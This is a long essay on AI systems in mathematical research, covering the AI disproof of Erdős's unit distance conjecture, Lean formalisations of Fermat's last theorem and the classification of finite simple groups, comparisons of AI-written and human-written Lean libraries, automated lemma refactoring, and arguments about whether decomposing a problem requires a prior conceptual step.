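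Mathematicians could have answered every question then open about the Monster, and every one about the $j$-function, without comparing the two numbers. But somebody who happened to know both connected them in a moment. *Moonshine* (2014) describes a clue to the same link that someone else had found no more than three years earlier. In 1975, Andrew Ogg noticed that a list of primes from the theory of functions like $j$ matched the primes that divide the size of the Monster, and he offered a bottle of whiskey for an explanation.

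Computers can help look for such matches. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a system that analysed data about knots and revealed a connection between their algebraic and geometric properties, which mathematicians then had to prove. Such a search can reveal a link nobody asked about, but someone still has to choose which data to compare.

### Number theory and distances in the plane

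The most closely examined AI proof that joins distant fields concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among $n$ points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? A grid gives many such pairs. Since $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, a large grid of whole-number points has pairs at distance $\sqrt{65}$ in 16 directions, and we can shrink the grid until this distance is 1. Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in many more ways, and got slightly more pairs than any fixed multiple of $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

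In May 2026, an internal model at OpenAI disproved this. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof in two main parts. The first part is geometric and starts with a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space with many complex coordinates. Many of the steps between the lattice's points must have size 1 in every coordinate. If we keep only one coordinate of each point, we get points in the plane, and each of these steps joins two points exactly 1 apart. With enough such steps and a sufficiently dense lattice, the number of these pairs exceeds Erdős's bound. The second part uses number theory to construct the lattices. A geometer can check the first part knowing only what conditions the lattices must satisfy.

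In this paper, nine mathematicians checked, simplified and somewhat generalised the argument, so the result is about as well verified as a new theorem can be. The improvement is tiny in their worked example, where $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but any positive $\varepsilon$ refutes the conjecture. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, adds that days later Anthropic reported a slightly weaker disproof by its own model.

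The number theory was already known. Its main ingredient is an infinite sequence of ever-larger number systems. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to construct such a sequence, and others had used it to design codes and pack spheres, but nobody had tried it on this problem. Daniel Litt, one of the nine, suggested that mathematicians had missed some good results because of specialisation, since most people working on a problem may not know the field that contains the solution. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one. But she saw no reason why anyone would have assembled such a group, or why its members would have agreed to work on this problem.

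Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Most people believed the conjecture and so didn't look for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman did look, and he knew the number theory. He considered using ever-larger number systems but found the idea daunting, and his attempt failed. Will Sawin explained that the obvious first step, replacing Erdős's grid with one from any other single number system of a suitable kind, gives the same bound as before. The bound improves only when the number systems keep growing while the relevant primes stay fixed, so an almost correct idea gave no sign of progress, as with Boolos's curious inference.

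Other AI proofs seem to cross fields, but mathematicians have checked them less thoroughly. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) finds recurring patterns in them, such as established methods used in new settings and probability applied to problems that involve no chance. It also finds uncited rediscoveries, so some of the apparent links between fields may already have been in the literature. According to Liu, about half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised 14. Liu also reports that a checking program, which he presents as one of his group's own systems, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, though a mistake doesn't necessarily invalidate a proof.

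We can't judge from a handful of famous cases how often important mathematics crosses fields, since people are more likely to remember surprising links. Counts of solved problems by field don't settle this either, because the ideas in a solution may come from other fields. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), for example, identified 717 records of open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and found them concentrated in a few fields. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites earlier work that found AI proofs emphasise combining disciplines over explaining methods. That finding fits the unit distance result but doesn't show that the combinations were important.

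### Walls or shared interfaces?

One interpretation of these cases is that fields are modules whose boundaries hide the links people need. Researchers in a field share journals, methods and beliefs about which questions are promising, much as engineers in an established firm share habits that can make them miss a better way to fit a product's components together. Wood's and Litt's comments support this interpretation, though they made them after seeing the solution. Moonshine supports it better, because both numbers were already known and somebody only had to compare them.

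The other reading is that links become possible because fields have interfaces. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. says that one mark of a good concept is that it reveals structure shared by different fields. His example is Euler's formula. If we draw a suitable network on a sphere, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is always 2. For a cube, this is $8 - 12 + 6$. On a surface with $g$ holes it is $2 - 2g$, so we can find out the shape of the surface by counting. This number is now called the Euler characteristic. The other idea of Rota's that Huh followed was to interpret certain numbers from combinatorics as Euler characteristics.

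The second reading better explains how people use a link once they suspect it. Huh could apply inequalities from geometry without developing them himself, and the OpenAI model could rely on existing theorems about number systems. Both proofs would have been much harder if every field had stated its results in terms that only insiders could use. But potential users can't learn from a theorem's statement alone that it applies to their problem, and the separation between fields makes such matches harder to notice. A person or program that knows many interfaces has a better chance of noticing one, as McKay did. Tsimerman's attempt shows that even someone who knows both fields may then have to work for a long time without encouragement.

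## Whether AI provers build reusable concepts

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems on a scale that no group of people could match. But a system could be excellent at proving stated lemmas and still depend on people for every concept it uses. Noticing that a few lines of a long proof would make a reusable lemma is harder than proving a lemma that somebody has already stated, and introducing a definition that other mathematicians adopt is harder still.

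### Following a known route

Some recent provers choose their own subgoals. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Hilbert, which splits a hard goal into subgoals and splits those again if necessary. Hilbert's developers reported that it solved 462 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics competition. Harmonic's prover Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with solutions in Lean, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025). These systems therefore find some interfaces without help. But a subgoal only has to help in one proof, and contestants can solve competition problems with concepts they already know.

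The largest results are formalisations, which put known mathematics into a form that Lean can check. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* runs from 7 to 17 August. Anthropic reports that the agents proved about 30,300 theorems, used 29,500 of them in the final proof, and wrote 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib.

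The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, describes as a shared tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Prove2Me keeps each theorem's statement and proof in separate files. Agents use the tree to decide what to prove next, and search plain-language descriptions to find theorems they can reuse. The agents therefore coordinated through interfaces, much as Parnas wanted programmers to.

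This is strong evidence that many workers can complete a huge proof in parallel once they share a list of statements. But the agents had Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof to follow. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, also occasionally told them which parts to do first.

In October, the start-up Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and agents directed by Axiom's staff wrote the 43.1-million-line Lean version in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* includes the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. The agents worked through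 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

Huxiu reports that the system found 34 serious errors in the published proof, including a false claim in a 1986 proof by Walter that the classification relied on. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap, using a 1976 theory of Solomon's. So the project produced at least one new interface between old results. It is hard to separate the agents' contribution from that of the two experts, though Huxiu calls the AI a discoverer.

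Lean's check on the final theorem is little evidence that other people can use the intermediate results. The statement of Fermat's last theorem matches the one already in Mathlib, so a clumsy definition somewhere in the proof may waste effort but can't make the theorem false. That definition could still cause a lot of trouble for anyone building on the intermediate results. Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, told Anthropic that AI formalisations are "now robust enough to be built upon", though this is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement.

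### Comparing AI-written and human-written libraries

In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino compared Mathlib with two other human-written libraries, CSLib for computer science and PhysLib for physics, and with four AI-generated ones. They counted a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if an AI system drafted some of it. They left out the proofs of Fermat's last theorem and the classification because building and analysing them takes a lot of resources.

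Their main measure is the number of inline claims per theorem. An inline claim is an intermediate fact that the author proves inside a longer proof. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the fact that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. We could prove this fact inside the main proof instead of as a separate lemma. Lean would accept the proof, but nobody could use the fact elsewhere.

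Some other measures concern how easily people can use a library:

- Text used once is the share of the library's text in definitions and theorems that it uses exactly once.
- An instance tells Lean that something belongs to a general class, for instance that the integers form a ring. Lean can then apply theorems about rings to the integers automatically.
- A private declaration is a definition or theorem that no other file can use.
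- An explicit argument is one that the user must supply. To use the lemma that $m$ divides $a + b$ if it divides $a$ and $b$, we have to supply the two facts about $a$ and $b$. Lean can work out $m$, $a$ and $b$ from these, so a considerate author makes those three arguments implicit.
- Unfolding replaces a term with its definition, as we did when we expanded $(y + mz)^3$ instead of using the rules for congruence. It often means that a proof has crossed an abstraction barrier.

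| Library | Inline claims per theorem | Text used once | Instances | Private | Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | Unfoldings per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.21 | 31% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% | 0.01 |
| CSLib | 0.31 | 36% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% | 0.01 |
| PhysLib | 0.64 | 43% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31% | 0.03 |
| FormalFrontier (AI) | 0.81 | 37% | 2.7% | 17.2% | 54% | 0.01 |
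| Tau Ceti (AI) | 0.89 | 42% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% | 0.01 |
| CSLib Frontier (AI) | 1.61 | 51% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% | 0.10 |
| Atlas (AI) | 3.22 | 61% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% | 0.14 |
| Mathlib's one-off proofs | 0.89 | – | 6.4% | 3.3% | 19% | – |

All four AI-generated libraries have more inline claims, fewer instances, more private declarations and more theorems with many explicit arguments than any of the three human-written ones. Their proofs are also longer, with median lengths of 22 to 49 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 in the human-written libraries. Differences in subject can't explain all of this, since CSLib Frontier covers the same subject as CSLib but has five times as many inline claims per theorem.

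The evidence about reuse is less clear. FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti have a smaller share of text used once than PhysLib does, and they unfold definitions no more often than Mathlib does. In Tau Ceti, other files use 42% of the declarations, compared with 29% in Mathlib. So some AI-generated libraries reuse their own results, although many more facts remain inside their proofs.

The last row of the table covers an archive where Mathlib's contributors keep proofs that they don't expect anyone to build on. It has as many inline claims per theorem as Tau Ceti and more than FormalFrontier, so those two libraries may have unusually many simply because they were written to reach particular theorems. But the archive resembles the rest of Mathlib on private declarations and explicit arguments, and is much closer to it on instances than the AI-generated libraries are, so a difference in purpose doesn't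 explain the gaps on those three measures.

Mathlib's age may explain some of them, because people have been refactoring it for years. A high share of private declarations isn't necessarily a fault. Parnas wanted programmers to hide whatever might change, and a maintainer can delete a private lemma without breaking anyone else's file.

Asher and Pellegrino also tried several dozen statistics and reported those that best illustrated the differences. They haven't tested whether refactoring a library moves the statistics in the right direction. AI systems leave more facts inside proofs than people do, but a trivial one-line claim counts as much as a substantial one, so we don't know how many of these facts should have been lemmas.

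### Finding lemmas in finished proofs

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, was one attempt to automate this kind of refactoring. It solved small programming problems, found pieces that its solutions had in common, and named the most useful ones for use in the next round. In one set of problems, it learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest element, used that to find the $n$th largest, and used that to sort.

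In 2024, Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined two language-model systems that built libraries of lemmas or functions for mathematics, and found that the systems rarely reused what was in them. Both systems had been reported to do better on mathematics problems, but the improvement seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers. A higher score is therefore poor evidence that a system has found reusable concepts.

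Other researchers extracted lemmas directly from existing proofs. Fu and colleagues cite REFACTOR, a neural network trained to do this, but point out that an extracted fragment usually stays as specific as it was in the original proof. Their own system, Proof-Refactor, also tries to generalise the fragment.

One of their examples is a competition problem about compact sets of rational numbers. A set of rationals is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that approaches a member of the set. The problem is to show that, for any sequence $K_0, K_1, \ldots$ of such sets, some compact set of rationals lies inside none of them.

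Suppose there were such a sequence. No $K_n$ contains all the rationals in an interval around 0, because some sequences of those rationals approach an irrational number. So for each $n$ we can choose a rational $q_n$ within $1/(n+1)$ of 0 but outside $K_n$. The set $S = \{0, q_0, q_1, \ldots\}$ is compact, because the $q_n$ approach 0. But no $K_n$ contains $S$, since $q_n$ is in $S$ and not in $K_n$.

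An AI system had proved this in 86 lines of Lean, showing from first principles that $S$ is compact. Fu and colleagues gave the proof to an ordinary coding agent with refactoring instructions, and the agent moved the compactness argument into a lemma almost unchanged. The lemma applied only to rationals within $1/(n+1)$ of 0, so it was unlikely to be useful elsewhere. Proof-Refactor instead stated that in any metric space, a sequence converges to $x$ if its $n$th term is always within $1/(n+1)$ of $x$. A theorem already in Mathlib then shows that $S$ is compact. The new proof took 52 lines.

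Proof-Refactor divides the job into four stages: extracting fragments, designing more general lemmas, proving them, and rewriting the original proof. Each stage runs in a new session that receives only the Lean file from the previous one. A second model, which doesn't edit the Lean code, suggests which fragments to extract and how to generalise them.

Fu and colleagues tested the system on 96 proofs of PutnamBench problems. An AI judge scored its results 4.19 on average, compared with 3.75 for the ordinary agent. The largest gain was in the quality of the lemmas' statements. In a sample of 28 problems, human reviewers agreed with the judge about which version was better 75% of the time.

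When the researchers removed the second model, the average improvement of 0.31 became a loss of 0.55. They concluded that separating lemma design from Lean editing helps. This is encouraging for factored cognition, since it suggests that a worker with limited context can design a good lemma if given a finished proof. But the main model was Claude Opus 4.6 and the second was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so removing the second also removed any knowledge in Gemini that was missing from Claude. Even the full system lost on 52% of the problems in this comparison and won on only 39%, so its average gain came from a minority of them. All the tests also involved single files, not libraries that many people share.

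### An expert's verdict on 62 definitions

Definitions are harder to automate than lemmas. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) asked Claude Code to formalise Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which states that a space's cohomology groups are trivial in degrees above the space's dimension. They wrote the statement in Lean and supplied a textbook proof. After nine days of work, the agent had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines. One of them, an expert on Mathlib, then reviewed the code as if someone had submitted it to a library.

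The agent had introduced 62 definitions, and the reviewer thought it got exactly one right. That definition concerns the inclusion of a closed set in a larger space. Mathlib already had the corresponding definition for open sets, and the agent had probably copied its design.

Some of the other definitions only renamed things that already had names. For example, the agent defined a term for "$n$ is less than the dimension of $X$", which is easy to write as an inequality. The new term can stop Lean's automatic tools from recognising the inequality. Other definitions were too narrow. The proof needed one construction only for abelian groups, so the agent defined it only for them, although it also makes sense for rings. Anyone who needs the general version will have to define it separately and transfer theorems from one to the other, as Buzzard had to do with localisations.

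AI agents then spent about two weeks revising the code in response to the review. They did well when the reviewer asked for a specific change, such as removing an unnecessary assumption from a theorem, even when this meant rewriting a lot of code. When asked to find similar improvements on their own, they found almost none that mattered. The reviewer also asked for an interface to cohomology, so that later proofs wouldn't have to unfold its definition. An agent produced a file of almost 800 lines by adding a lemma whenever a proof needed one. Later proofs became cleaner, but a human designer would have looked for a few important properties that covered most needs. The definitions did not noticeably improve.

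Ilin and Nugent think the difference lies in what an agent can check. Lean can immediately confirm that a theorem still holds without an assumption, but a definition is good only if it suits proofs that nobody has written yet. Parnas faced the same difficulty when he tried to predict which parts of a program would change.

This is a detailed study of one theorem with one reviewer, who was also an author. The reviewer had no human first draft to compare with the agent's, and people don't always get definitions right the first time either. Mathlib's contributors, for example, needed three attempts at fraction fields.

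The agents may also be improving. Axiom used AI agents to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related subjects. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that an in-house expert first taught the agents taste, and that Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, says they have since picked it up on their own. But this is a company's account of its own product, so an outside review of the definitions would be better evidence.

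A definition can also be wrong. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that missed a condition at the end of a long definition in a logic textbook. Such conditions stop us from assuming that one number is prime and concluding that every number is. While proving a later theorem, an agent repeatedly got stuck on cases that involved the faulty rule, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents that inherited such mistakes tended to work around them, so human experts had to trace them to their source. Dividing the work had made the mistake harder to find, because the agents that ran into it hadn't written the definition.

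### Concepts that other people adopt

Programs have been inventing mathematical definitions for decades. In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR combined simple operations on whole numbers to define the numbers that are divisible by how many divisors they have. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton called these refactorable numbers, and other mathematicians have since proved theorems about them. Two mathematicians had already defined them in 1990 under another name. The definition has interested mathematicians, but it is more of a curiosity than a concept that makes hard problems easier.

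This line of research is called automated theory formation. In 2025, George Tsoukalas and colleagues used language models to develop rules for deciding which new concepts are interesting. They tested the rules in elementary number theory and finite fields, where people already know many of the useful concepts. Such tests can show whether a program rediscovers good concepts, but not whether it would find one that people have missed.

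Asvin G. argues that current AI systems can't form a new concept while working on a problem. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, searches for moves using a neural network trained to pick out promising ones. The network changes only between games, through further training. He thinks language models' concepts are likewise fixed while they reason about a problem.

To show what is missing, he considers a plain board of 64 squares with two opposite corners removed, and asks whether dominoes can cover the other 62. We learn almost nothing from a failed attempt about whether another arrangement would work. But if we colour the squares like a chessboard, every domino covers one square of each colour. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and dominoes can't cover them all. Colours weren't part of the problem, so somebody had to think of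 them while working on it.

Asvin G.'s claim is too strong if any new definition counts as a concept. A model's parameters stay fixed while it works, but it can write down a definition and use it from then on, as Ilin and Nugent's agent did 62 times in one project. The evidence better supports a weaker claim that these systems can introduce definitions but are poor at judging which ones will be useful beyond the current proof.

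AI proofs of new theorems might be a better place to look for new concepts than formalisations of old ones. But the best-known examples so far, such as the unit distance disproof, rely heavily on existing ideas, as do some of OpenAI's October manuscripts. Some new concepts may have gone unnoticed because the proofs are hard to follow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes many of the AI labs' recent papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds". It also reports that Anders Hansen's team found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match the accompanying paper. Even when mathematicians can read a proof, finding the concept in it can take a long time, as it did with Dirichlet's, from which readers took decades to extract the concept of a character.

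OpenAI also announced in October 2026 that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted the result in November after checking that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, though they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

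The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". The other half of the problem is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no comparable earlier work that an AI system could build on for this half, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

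## The argument that a conceptual step must come before decomposition

Witten's remark about ten Balabans suggests that extra people can help once someone has found a promising approach. It is less clear that they can help to find one. The argument that they can't has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some problems have no useful division in terms of the concepts people already have.
2. Once someone has the right concept, the rest of the problem divides into lemmas that people can prove separately.
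3. To find the concept, one mind has to hold more of the problem than a worker with limited time and context ever sees.
4. Therefore, such workers will fail on these problems unless someone gives them the concept.

Different people have defended different parts of this argument. Avigad gives reasons for premise 2, and so do Commelin and Topaz, who recommend abstraction boundaries as a way to manage complexity in mathematical research. Brooks's claim that consistent designs come from one or two minds is close to premise 3. Neither Avigad nor Parnas asserts the whole argument. Parnas even gave a method for finding a good division, listing the decisions that are likely to change, which several people can do together. Rafael Harth comes closest to the whole argument in a sequence of posts about factored cognition. He concluded that working out how to decompose a problem is a large part of solving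 it, and that people seem mostly unable to decompose this part.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough to show that the workers fail, as long as they can solve these problems only by dividing them usefully. Premise 2 explains why giving them the concept would help.

### What "non-decomposable" can mean

People who call a problem non-decomposable may mean that nobody can split it into small steps of any kind. No problem that a computer can solve is non-decomposable in this sense, because a computer works by tiny steps, such as copying a digit, that a person could carry out without knowing what they were for. If a computer could imitate a mathematician who finds a new concept, people could divide that work too. They could even find proofs by checking every possible string of symbols, shortest first. But with 100 symbols there are $10^{2000}$ strings of length 1,000, so they would never finish checking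 them.

Premise 1 is more plausible if it means that nobody can split the problem into a manageable number of steps that make sense to the workers. A first-order proof of Boolos's inference, for example, has only simple steps, but far too many for anyone to write down.

Someone may also mean that people can't check the parts separately, which is a different matter from how much effort the work takes. Lean can check a proof of 13 million lines one theorem at a time, however its authors found it. The calculation of a graph's chromatic polynomial is also easy to divide, but checking that every piece is log-concave doesn't show that the whole polynomial is.

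### The elementary proof of the prime number theorem

The prime number theorem states that the number of primes up to $x$, divided by $x/\log x$, approaches 1 as $x$ grows. This ratio is about 1.08 at a million and 1.04 at a trillion. Goldfeld's *The Elementary Proof of the Prime Number Theorem* describes how mathematicians tried to prove the theorem using only basic facts about whole numbers and logarithms. In 1852, Pafnuty Chebyshev showed that the ratio stays between about 0.921 and 1.106 for large $x$. By 1892, James Joseph Sylvester had narrowed this to between 0.956 and 1.045, but nothing in his complicated calculations showed how to reach 1. He thought mathematicians would probably have to wait for someone "so far surpassing Tchebychef in insight and penetration" as Chebyshev surpassed ordinary people.

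Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved the theorem in 1896 using functions of complex numbers. In a lecture in Copenhagen, Hardy (1922) called an elementary proof, meaning one without such functions, "extraordinarily unlikely". He said that if anyone produced one, mathematicians would have to throw out their books and rewrite the theory.

In March 1948, Atle Selberg found a formula that made such a proof possible. Let $\vartheta(x)$ be the sum of $\log p$ over all primes $p$ up to $x$. The prime number theorem is equivalent to the statement that $\vartheta(x)/x$ approaches 1. Selberg proved that

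$$\vartheta(x)\log x + \sum_{p \le x} \vartheta\!\left(\frac{x}{p}\right)\log p = 2x\log x + O(x),$$

where $O(x)$ stands for an error no larger than a constant times $x$.

Let $a$ and $A$ be the lowest and highest values that $\vartheta(x)/x$ keeps coming close to as $x$ grows. By April, Selberg knew that $a + A = 2$. If $x$ is large and $\vartheta(x)$ is about $ax$, then the left side is at most about $(a + A)x\log x$, because each $\vartheta(x/p)$ is at most about $Ax/p$ and the sum of $(\log p)/p$ over the primes up to $x$ is about $\log x$. Therefore $a + A$ is at least 2. The same argument with an $x$ for which $\vartheta(x)$ is about $Ax$ shows that $a + A$ is at most 2. But Selberg couldn't rule out, for example, $a = 0.96$ and $A = 1.04$.

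In July, Paul Erdős heard about the formula from a colleague, Paul Turán, and started using it to study the gaps between primes. Selberg, who hadn't finished his own work on the formula, tried to discourage him by saying he doubted it was strong enough. By Selberg's account, Erdős was working on the problem on Thursday 15 July and had a proof by Saturday morning at the latest. He showed that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of primes between $x$ and $(1+\varepsilon)x$ is more than a fixed multiple of $x/\log x$ once $x$ is large. On Sunday, Selberg used this result to prove the prime number theorem.

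His proof assumes that $a$ and $A$ differ and reaches a contradiction. Suppose they are 0.96 and 1.04, and choose an $x$ for which $\vartheta(x)/x$ is near $A$. By the formula, the ratio at $x/p$ must then be near $a$ for most primes $p$. Let $r$ be a small prime for which the ratio at $x/r$ is near $a$. By the formula applied to $x/r$, the ratio at $x/rq$ must be near $A$ for most primes $q$. Now suppose $q$ is slightly larger than $p/r$. Then $x/rq$ is slightly smaller than $x/p$, but $\vartheta$ would have to be larger there, which is impossible because $\vartheta$ never decreases. So every prime between $p/r$ and about $1.08p/r$ is an exception. By Erdős's result, there are too many such primes for them all to be exceptions.

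For nearly a century, this problem seemed to be a good example for premise 1. People could improve the constants, but not reach a proof that way. Yet Selberg's formula involves only primes and logarithms, which Chebyshev also had, so a useful division in existing concepts was already available in 1852. Hardy knew the subject as well as anyone and still misjudged it, so we should be very cautious about claiming that a problem has no such division. The theory didn't need rewriting either. According to *Prime number theorem*, mathematicians hoped the new methods would shed light on the zeta function, the complex function behind the 1896 proofs, but the methods didn't give the sharp error term they expected.

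If a defender of premise 1 counts the formula itself as the missing concept, because the later work relied on it, then the premise means little more than that some problems stay undivided until someone sees how to divide them. Boolos's inference is better evidence, because logicians can prove that without a further axiom or concept, no first-order proof of it is short enough to be feasible.

The episode is also mixed evidence for premise 2. Two people finished the proof within days of starting to work from the formula, but Selberg had already had the formula for four months. He also needed more than the weaker result about gaps, that the ratio of each prime to the one before approaches 1. Erdős (1949) wrote in *On a New Method in Elementary Number Theory* that Selberg used the ideas of Erdős's proof as well as its conclusion. The right interface can also leave most of the difficulty in place.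 Adiprasito, Huh and Katz still had to prove their three properties for every matroid. Premise 2 is therefore true only as a tendency, unless we refuse to call a concept "right" until the rest of the problem divides.

### Subproblems that hide complexity

Harth started by asking what a subproblem is. A chess player learns many things by thinking about a position for an hour, and also by working out whether to move a bishop to a particular square, but we would call only the second a subproblem. Harth's explanation is that its result is short. The player may need to remember only that the move is terrible, whereas an hour of general thought produces ideas that are hard to summarise. On this account, a good decomposition hides as much complexity as possible.

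He compared this to a program of 900,000 lines. If an amateur can write 50 lines an hour, 100 amateurs working 30 hours a week should finish in six weeks. Harth thought this estimate was too low by at least a factor of 20, because every line becomes harder to write as the program grows. But if the program splits into three parts with simple interfaces, each team's job is only slightly harder than writing a separate program of 300,000 lines.

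A better measure than length is how much of an answer someone has to consider at once. To sort a million names, two people can each sort half and a third can merge the lists. Each answer is half a million names long, but the third person only has to compare two names at a time.

Harth's argument against dividing the search for a decomposition is based on how people come to ask good questions. Someone trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes may begin by assuming there are finitely many and looking for a contradiction. It takes them some time to see that they could ask how to construct a new prime from any finite list. Suppose each answered question adds a fraction $c$ of a person's current understanding. Someone who starts with 1 unit reaches $(1+c)^t$ after $t$ questions. If $c = 0.1$, a worker with time for 20 questions reaches 6.7. For a person who thinks for years, $c$ may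 be only a thousandth as large, but after 100,000 questions they reach $1.0001^{100{,}000}$, or about 22,000.

This model is very rough, and its conclusion depends on every worker starting again from 1. If six workers in a row could each start from the previous worker's understanding, they would reach $1.1^{120}$, or about 93,000, with only 20 questions each. Harth doubted that they could, because they would have to put everything they had learned into text. He gave an 85% probability that Ought would fail to show that people who didn't know the material, and had at most 30 minutes each, could solve the hardest exercise in a textbook.

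### How much one mind has to hold

Raymond Arnold suggested another reason for premise 3 in a draft post, *The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*. People make new concepts out of existing ones, and Arnold argued that they can do this only if they hold all the parts in mind at once. He put the limit at four to seven chunks, or perhaps ten with a whiteboard, though he admitted he had made up the ten. If he is right, nobody could directly invent an idea with 30 parts.

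But people can turn several chunks into one. A learner who at first has to track five parts of a concept eventually thinks of it as a single thing, and Arnold thought good explanations speed this up. Matuschak's *Learning increasingly complex ideas may amount to forming larger effective chunk sizes* quotes the psychologist George Miller, who similarly suggested in 1956 that memorising may simply be the formation of chunks.

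This makes Arnold's hypothesis weaker support for premise 3 than it first appears. Six concepts with five parts each cover all 30 parts, and a person can hold six chunks. If people can build up to an idea in steps of this size, no single step requires anyone to hold the whole problem in mind in detail. A worker with 15 minutes has enough memory for the last step, but not enough time to learn the six concepts well enough for each to become one chunk.

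Harth reached a similar conclusion in *Intuition*, where he discussed an objection by the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah. When people asked the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan how he had solved a hard problem, he said he had asked himself what the answer should be and seen that it was a continued fraction. Shah remarked that this doesn't sound very decomposable. Harth replied that all thinking is like this to some extent, since we can't observe how we catch a ball either, and that experts have learned to do more in a single step, usually by seeing a very large number of examples. He concluded that a group of workers can start with experts but can't significantly add to what those experts do in one step.

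The main reply to premise 3 is that many people could propose concepts and others could test them on small lemmas, without anyone seeing the whole problem. Such tests can be quick. One theorem prover solved a version of Boolos's problem in a few milliseconds once it had the right definition. If people proposed a million definitions and a prover spent a second on each, the tests would take less than 12 days.

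This works only if somebody proposes a suitable candidate. In the puzzle about covering 62 squares with dominoes, suppose the workers already know to colour the board with two colours so that every domino covers one square of each. Neighbouring squares must then have different colours, so each worker could colour a square after looking at just one neighbour that is already coloured. But none of these small tasks would suggest using colours to someone who hadn't thought of it.

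### Translating between two structures

A concept that connects two parts of a problem has to suit both of them. John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, makes a general version of this point in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*. His first example is the designer Don Norman's old fridge, which had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator". Norman wanted to set the two temperatures independently, but each control affected both compartments. One adjusted the only thermostat, and the other how the fridge shared cold air between the compartments.

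In a simplified version, suppose the freezer needs $F$ units of cooling and the other compartment needs $R$. The fridge must produce $F + R$ units and send a share $F/(F+R)$ to the freezer. If $F = 6$ and $R = 2$, the settings are eight units and a share of 3/4. To get one more unit in the freezer, the owner has to change both settings, to nine units and 7/9. A better interface would let the owner choose $F$ and $R$, and calculate the settings from them.

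The designer of this interface has to know what the owner wants and how the fridge works, which supports premise 3, but needs only a few facts about each. Wentworth argues that good interfaces are especially scarce when the underlying system is complex, as in contract law, where even a summary of the key parts would fill a book. He cites as evidence the large sums people pay lawyers, accountants and programmers to translate what they want into the terms of such systems. These fees are only indirect evidence, since clients also pay for other things, such as someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

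Two specialists may also fail to notice that they need a translation. Wentworth once listened to a designer and an engineer argue for about half an hour over moving one part of a web page to the top. The designer's tools built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down, so only the engineer thought everything else would have to move. Either could have solved the problem by learning one fact about the other's tools, but neither knew to ask.

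### Is a definable concept ever new?

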